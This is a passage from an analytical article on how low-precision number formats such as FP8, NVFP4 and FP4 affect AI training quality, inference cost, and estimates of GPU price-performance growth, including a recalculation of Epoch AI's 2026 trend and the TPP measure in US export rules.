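FP8 has largely passed this test. The Chinese company DeepSeek used FP8 to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. Castro and colleagues credit 8-bit training with part of that model's efficiency, and they treat FP8 as lossless in their own comparisons. NVIDIA drew on DeepSeek's method for the FP8 baseline in its 2025 study of NVFP4.

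In that study, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% for NVFP4 and 62.62% for FP8). In coding, the NVFP4 model averaged 56.67% and the FP8 model 59.52%, but NVIDIA suspected this difference was noise.

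Only part of the NVFP4 run used 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA kept the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks in BF16. These blocks held 16% of the model's linear layers, which multiply inputs by weights. The multiplications inside attention also used formats with more than 4 bits. When NVIDIA put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss climbed instead of falling. The layers that did use FP4 needed special treatment, such as stochastic rounding of the error signals, which rounds 2.2 to 2 four times out of five and to 3 the rest of the time so that rounding errors average out.

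The 2025 study tested accuracy, not speed. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the study simulated NVFP4 by rounding numbers to the format and converting them back. NVIDIA has since used real 4-bit multiplications in much larger runs. It trained the 120-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 25 trillion tokens and the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion.

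NVIDIA compared the formats by switching copies of Ultra to BF16 after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and training each for another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second Ultra in BF16 from the start. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. This is encouraging, but each copy started from weights produced by FP4 training, so the test can't show what loss a model trained in BF16 throughout would have reached. The smallest gap, 0.03% for the last copy, is weaker evidence because training was diverging in both formats. Switching to BF16 didn't stop the divergence, so low precision probably wasn't sustaining it.

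In October, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) published a stricter comparison, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* They trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in both NVFP4 and BF16. With their best method, which kept the last 15% of layers in BF16, the NVFP4 models finished with losses just under 1.2% and 0.81% higher. When they put all the layers of the smaller model in FP4, it trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged, a problem that a short trial would have missed.

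In most of the network, DeepSeek's newest models use FP4 in a way that mainly saves memory and does not speed up arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, trained on 33 trillion tokens, that stores the weights of its expert sub-networks in FP4. DeepSeek adapts the model to this format after pretraining, and during that stage it converts the weights to FP8 before multiplying. On current chips, multiplying FP4 weights by FP8 activations has the same peak speed as using FP8 for both.

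### What a low-precision operation is worth

Researchers have tried to put a price on lost precision by treating it as a loss of model size. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models and found that a model with N parameters and P bits behaves like a full-precision model with fewer parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/k))³

Here k is a constant fitted to the results. The exponent is 3 because weights, activations and stored attention values each lose precision. The compute an operation takes is roughly proportional to P, so there is a best number of bits, which Kumar and colleagues put at 7 or 8. They estimated that below 4 bits a model would have to be more than four times as large to compensate. They fitted the formula to integer formats, and their largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

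Better training methods have since lowered the optimum. *QuEST* (2025) put it at around 4 bits. Castro and colleagues separated two kinds of damage. Low precision in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, acts like a loss of parameters. In the backward pass, when it learns from its errors, low precision acts like a loss of training data:

loss = (A/(N × eff_N)^α + B/(D × eff_D)^β)^γ + E

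D is the number of training tokens, eff_N and eff_D are efficiencies between 0 and 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. If eff_D were 0.8, for example, the model would need 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much data. If arithmetic were twice as fast, training would still finish 1.6 times as quickly.

The arithmetic speed-up depends on which passes use FP4. The forward pass is about a third of the work and the backward pass two thirds. Compared with using FP8 throughout, using FP4 only in the forward pass gives a speed-up of 1/(1/6 + 2/3) = 1.2, using it only in the backward pass gives 1.5, and using it in both gives 2.

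Castro and colleagues concluded that FP4 might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3, but they fitted their formula to models with 30 to 200 million parameters. Agrusa and colleagues note that a close variant of their method trains small models entirely in FP4 without trouble, and their 8-billion-parameter model shows that this doesn't carry over to larger ones. The formulas also lack a settled theory. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still models low precision as a loss of parameters, while *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) notes that the alternative is to add a separate error term, and that no theory yet shows which is right.

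The clearest evidence that equal FLOP/s can have unequal value comes from comparing the two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, which have the same peak speed. In its 2025 study, NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model in each and found that MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss. An MXFP4 operation in that experiment was therefore worth about 74% (1/1.36) of an NVFP4 operation.

### Serving a model in NVFP4

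For inference, the best public test of the extra speed is SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5*. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion per token. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis ran it in FP8 on the H200, which has no FP4 hardware, and in NVFP4 on the B200. At 80 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $1.06 on the H200 and $0.29 on the B200, so the B200 produced 3.65 times as many tokens per dollar. At other speeds, the ratio was between 3.24 and 3.65.

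This gain is larger than the chips' dense peaks would suggest. The B200's dense FP4 peak of 9,000 TFLOP/s is 4.5 times the H200's dense FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, but the B200 costs 1.38 times as much per hour, so faster arithmetic alone can explain a gain of at most about 3.3 times per dollar.

SemiAnalysis also ran the FP8 model on the B200, which splits the 3.65 into two factors. Changing the chip but not the format gave 1.22x. This is close to the 1.21x that SemiAnalysis expected if memory speed were the bottleneck, and well below the 1.64x it expected if arithmetic were. Switching from FP8 to NVFP4 on the B200 gave the other 2.98x, even though that switch only doubles the dense peak.

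The second step changed the number of GPUs as well as the format, from eight for the FP8 model to four for the NVFP4 model. At one byte per parameter, the FP8 weights take up about 744 GB, slightly more than the 720 GB that four B200s hold. The NVFP4 weights take up little more than half as much. Running a model on fewer GPUs reduces the time the GPUs spend exchanging data.

In one of its measurements, SemiAnalysis kept the number of GPUs constant. With four requests at a time on eight B200s, each GPU produced 417 tokens per second in FP8 and 579 in NVFP4, a gain of only 1.39x. On four GPUs, the NVFP4 model produced 1,039 tokens per second per GPU. This single result is from a light load, where arithmetic matters least, but it suggests that much of the gain per GPU there came from fitting the model onto fewer chips. Buyers get that benefit of NVFP4 whatever the chip's peak FLOP/s.

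SemiAnalysis didn't compare the quality of the answers, so the 3.65x is a like-for-like gain only if the NVFP4 version of GLM-5 is as good as the FP8 version. When NVIDIA launched Blackwell, it claimed up to 30 times the H200's inference performance. Patel and Nishball noted that the company had run the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8, in a setup that suited the H200 especially badly.

### Why a mixed workload falls short of the FP4 peak

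When a job uses two formats, the slower one lowers the average speed by more than its share of the operations suggests. Suppose a GB200 does 90% of its operations in FP4 at 10 PFLOP/s and 10% in BF16 at 2.5 PFLOP/s. Each quadrillion operations then takes 0.9/10 + 0.1/2.5 = 0.13 seconds. The BF16 operations take 31% of that time, and the average speed is 1/0.13 ≈ 7.7 PFLOP/s.

The table repeats the calculation for other chips, using their dense peaks. The last row uses the share of linear layers that NVIDIA kept in BF16 in its 2025 study.

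| Share of operations in BF16 | GB200 (PFLOP/s) | GB300 (PFLOP/s) | Rubin (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 10 | 19.7 |
| 16% | 6.8 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

Rubin loses the most because its BF16 speed has grown much less than its FP4 speed. With 16% of operations in BF16, it runs at less than half its dense FP4 peak, and its advantage over the GB200 falls from 3.5x to 2.3x. Developers can recover some of the lost speed by using FP8 for the sensitive layers, as NVIDIA suggests. On the GB200, running 10% of operations in FP8 would reduce the average speed only to 9.1 PFLOP/s.

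Real runs are slower still, because they also spend time on memory, communication and other work that shorter formats don't speed up. Castro and colleagues cite an earlier 4-bit integer method that could in theory have made multiplications four times as fast. In practice, it made them 2.2 times as fast and training as a whole at most 35% faster.

An FP4 operation should therefore count as a full operation only when the result is as good as 16-bit arithmetic would have given. When the result is worse, the fair measure is the time needed to reach the same quality. On the GB200, a training run with 10% of its operations in BF16 and the rest in FP4 could at best process tokens 7.7/2.5 ≈ 3.1 times as fast as one entirely in BF16. If it needed 20% more tokens to reach the same loss, it would amount to 3.1/1.2 ≈ 2.6 times as much computing, while the dense peaks differ by a factor of 4.

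## How much does the choice of figure change price-performance trends?

The choice of figure can change the trend substantially. From the A100 in 2020 to the GB200 in late 2024, peak speed per dollar grew by about 15% a year in 32-bit arithmetic, 30% in dense BF16 and 76% by the headline figure. Epoch AI's estimates, the best known, vary much less because each one either uses a single number format or adjusts for the number of bits. The adjustment doesn't completely remove the effect of the format, though. Epoch's latest estimate is 49% a year, and it falls to about 40% if NVIDIA's GB300 is counted at its 16-bit speed.

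### Epoch's estimates up to 2023

Price-performance is a chip's peak operations per second divided by its price. In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that their FP32 (ordinary 32-bit) FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or about 33% growth a year. For the 26 of these GPUs that were common in machine learning research, the doubling time was 2.07 years.

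For the 91 GPUs with 16-bit figures, Epoch found a price-performance doubling time of 2.30 years, not significantly different from the FP32 result. But the uncertainty was wide (1.69 to 3.62 years), and in 2019 Bergal had found a large difference between formats, with estimated doubling times of 4.4 years in FP32, 3.0 years in FP16, and 1.8 years in FP16 with fused multiply-and-add operations. Epoch suspected that the fastest of these trends was based on only nine data points.

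Epoch AI's 2023 study covers 47 AI chips and uses dense figures, so sparsity does not inflate its trends. It lists the H100 at about 990 TFLOP/s in FP16 rather than the 1,979 on NVIDIA's datasheet. FP32 operations per dollar grew by about 39% a year, doubling every 2.1 years.

That trend leaves out most of what AI developers gained from tensor cores. Epoch estimated that tensor cores running FP16 were 8 to 10 times as fast as the same chips' ordinary FP32 units. At the historical rate of one doubling every 2.3 years, an eightfold gain in speed would take about seven years. Epoch had tensor-core FP16 figures for only eight chips and gave no growth rate for them.

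The number format can also change which chip looks like the best buy. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, had the best FP32 price-performance in the 2023 study. When Epoch counted 4-bit integer operations instead, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many per dollar.

### Checking the chip database for sparse figures

Epoch AI's later work uses a database of more than 180 AI chips. Epoch AI takes the chips' speeds from manufacturers' datasheets, which could easily have introduced sparse figures into the database, since some NVIDIA datasheets list only sparse figures.

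Epoch AI's series on 16-bit performance uses dense figures for NVIDIA's main chips. It lists tensor-core speeds of 310 TFLOP/s for the A100, 990 for the H100, and 2,500 for both the GB200 and Blackwell Ultra, which match the dense speeds after rounding. In the series, 16-bit performance grows by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. This is growth in speed per chip, not per dollar, so it isn't directly comparable with the other estimates.

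The series does have a different inconsistency. It lists ordinary FP16 speed separately from tensor-core speed, at 130 and 990 TFLOP/s for the H100. For the B200 and Blackwell Ultra, however, the ordinary FP16 entries repeat the tensor-core figures. A trend fitted to the ordinary FP16 entries would therefore show a large jump at Blackwell caused by a change in what was counted.

### Four growth rates from the same two chips

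Comparing the A100 with the GB200 shows how much the choice of figure can matter. Epoch AI lists the A100's release price as $15,000, and its 2026 data imply a price of about $37,300 for the GB200. The two chips came out about 4.5 years apart.

| What is counted | A100 | GB200 | Gain per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 on ordinary cores (TFLOP/s) | 19 | 90 | 1.9x | 15% |
| Dense BF16 (TFLOP/s) | 312 | 2,500 | 3.2x | 30% |
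| Total Processing Performance | 4,992 | 40,000 | 3.2x | 30% |
| Headline figure (TFLOP/s) | 624 | 20,000 | 12.9x | 76% |

In dense BF16, the A100 offers 312/15,000 = 0.0208 TFLOP/s per dollar and the GB200 offers 2,500/37,300 = 0.0670, which is 3.2 times as much. With headline figures, the increase is 4 times larger, entirely because the A100's figure is for 16-bit numbers and the GB200's is for 4-bit numbers. Sparsity doubles both chips' headline figures, so it doesn't affect the growth rate. It would distort the trend only if the starting figure were dense, as for a chip made before 2020, and the final figure were sparse.

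A buyer who moved all their workloads from BF16 on the A100 to FP4 on the GB200, with equally good results, would gain the full 12.9x without using sparsity, but few workloads allow this.

These rates also depend on the A100's price. In the methodology for its chip sales data, Epoch AI cites reports that A100s cost around $10,000 in 2023. Starting from that price would lower annual growth in dense BF16 per dollar to 19% and headline growth to 61%. Adjusting for inflation would raise all the rates, because the A100's price is in 2020 dollars.

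Counting only FP32 operations errs in the opposite direction from using the headline figure. Our World in Data's *Computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses Epoch's database but counts only FP32 operations, so it leaves out the tensor cores, which perform most AI computation. Our World in Data chose FP32 to keep comparisons consistent across hardware, and it acknowledges that newer GPUs often support faster, less precise formats. That consistency is useful for a long historical chart, but FP32 units have become a small part of what buyers of AI chips pay for. At Epoch's 2025 price of $26,000 for an H100, the GB200 offers about 6% less FP32 speed per dollar than the H100, but about 76% more dense BF16 speed per dollar.

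The description of the Our World in Data chart also wrongly attributes the speeds to "AI-specific benchmark tests", when they are theoretical peaks from datasheets.

### TPP and the export rules

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is an attempt to put all formats on the same scale. It multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each value, so an FP4 operation counts for a quarter as much as a BF16 one. The measure comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a US rule that restricts sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. Its strictest category includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP per square millimetre of chip) of at least 5.92.

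Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* (2026) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add pairs per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 converts pairs to operations. The A100 completes 156 trillion pairs per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just over the main threshold.

The export rules count dense speed, as the government's examples show. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licences to export chips to China if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a separate limit. It named NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 at its dense speed but would have about 31,700 at its sparse speed, well over the TPP limit. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,800 at its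 dense 16-bit speed, just under the TPP limit.

The design of NVIDIA's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, also makes sense only if TPP measures dense performance. Its dense TPP is 2,368, slightly below the 2,400 at which one of the rule's lower categories begins. Using its sparse performance would double the figure to 4,736.

Many chips can run several number formats. Epoch AI calculates a score for each format and uses the highest. If halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, every format gets the same score, and the move to shorter formats adds nothing to the trend. The table uses dense speeds to show where halving the bits doesn't exactly double the speed.

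| Chip | TPP in BF16 | TPP in the shortest format | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 (INT4) | 1 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 (FP8) | 1 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 (FP4) | 1 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 60,000 (FP4) | 1.5 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 (FP4) | 2.19 |

TPP cancels the effect of the number format up to the GB200, which scores 40,000 in BF16, FP8 and FP4. It stops doing so with the GB300, because NVIDIA raised only the FP4 speed, and the problem grows with Rubin. Whatever Rubin costs, its improvement over the GB300 will be about 46% larger in TPP per dollar than in dense BF16 per dollar.

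Epoch measures the same chips differently when it estimates how much computing power companies have bought. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) converts chips into "H100-equivalents" using each chip's fastest format of 8 bits or more. This excludes FP4, so a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, the same as a GB200. By TPP, a GB300 counts as about 3.8 H100s.

The choice can affect policy arguments too. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026, depending on whether the calculation uses Blackwell's FP8 or FP4 speed.

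### Recalculating Epoch's 2026 trend

Unlike its earlier estimates, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate uses TPP instead of FP32 and weights chips by how much buyers spent on them. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch divides the combined TPP of all chips sold by their combined price in 2025 dollars. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years.

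Price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips took over. The overall growth estimate therefore depends heavily on how Epoch scores Blackwell, especially the GB300, which accounted for 53% of spending in the last quarter.

Epoch's published numbers show that it scores the GB300 by its FP4 speed, which gives a TPP of 60,000. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a 2025 price of $26,000, and Epoch's table gives the GB300 2.33 times as much performance per dollar. A TPP of 60,000 therefore implies a GB300 price of about $42,000, which is within Epoch's range of $38,000 to $49,000. A TPP of 40,000 would imply a price of about $28,000, less than the older GB200's. Epoch also describes the GB300 as roughly 200 times as powerful as NVIDIA's P100 from 2016, which has a TPP of about 300, and this too implies a score of about 60,000.

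Epoch's table has enough detail to recalculate the trend with the GB300 at its 16-bit speed. The results that follow are a recalculation, not Epoch's own estimates:

1. For each quarter, multiply each chip's performance per dollar by the amount spent on it, add up the results, and divide by total spending. With the published values, this reproduces Epoch's growth rate of 49%.
2. Reduce the GB300's performance per dollar to two-thirds of its listed value, because 40,000 is two-thirds of 60,000.
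3. Fit an exponential trend to the 12 quarters again.

Price-performance growth falls to about 40% a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.7 to 2.0 years. The table shows the quarters around the change, with values scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Quarter | Epoch's values | With the GB300 at its 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
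| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 1.91 |

Measured by dense BF16 per dollar, price-performance didn't improve in the last quarter of 2025. The GB300 has the same BF16 speed as the GB200 but costs more, so it offers about 12% less BF16 performance per dollar, though 32% more TPP. It also has about 100 GB more memory, which neither measure includes.

The recalculated rate suits buyers who use BF16 or FP8, because the GB300 scores 40,000 in both. For buyers whose models run equally well in FP4, the extra speed is real and Epoch's score is reasonable. The new rate is inside Epoch's 90% interval, but that interval reflects how much the quarterly values vary around the trend, not uncertainty about which format to count.

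The recalculation leaves AMD's chips, most of Google's and several others unadjusted because Epoch's table combines them as "Other". If any of their scores are based on a short format, 16-bit growth would differ slightly from 40%.

The change also affects comparisons with Epoch's earlier work. In 2022, Epoch considered a doubling time of less than two years implausible given the data it had. The 2026 estimate is below two years, while the recalculated one is just above. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2022 therefore comes from the extra FP4 speed, though the two studies also cover different chips and years.

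### How much depends on prices

Epoch warns that its 2026 estimate uses theoretical peaks, and that software, memory and networking can make real performance per dollar very different. Its prices are also uncertain because most of these chips have no list price. Epoch estimates one representative price per chip from media reports, executives' statements and the value of orders. Its range for the GB200 is $33,000 to $42,000. It keeps each chip's price constant over time, except for the H100 and H200, so it misses later discounts on the other chips. The prices also leave out the rest of the server.

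A larger problem is that Epoch doesn't price all chips the same way. For NVIDIA's chips, it uses what customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's large profit margin. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips for their own data centres, so Epoch uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. As Epoch acknowledges, this makes Google's and Amazon's chips look like better value. On these prices, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 in the last quarter of 2025, and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times as much.

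Both chips entered the data in 2024, so they raise the growth rate as well as the level. Leaving them out, with the GB300 at Epoch's original score, lowers growth from 49% to about 40% a year, as much as changing the GB300's format does. Making both changes lowers it to about 30% a year, a doubling time of about 2.6 years. The two chips were real purchases and belong in an average of industry spending, but a company that has to buy its chips from NVIDIA couldn't have got them at those prices.
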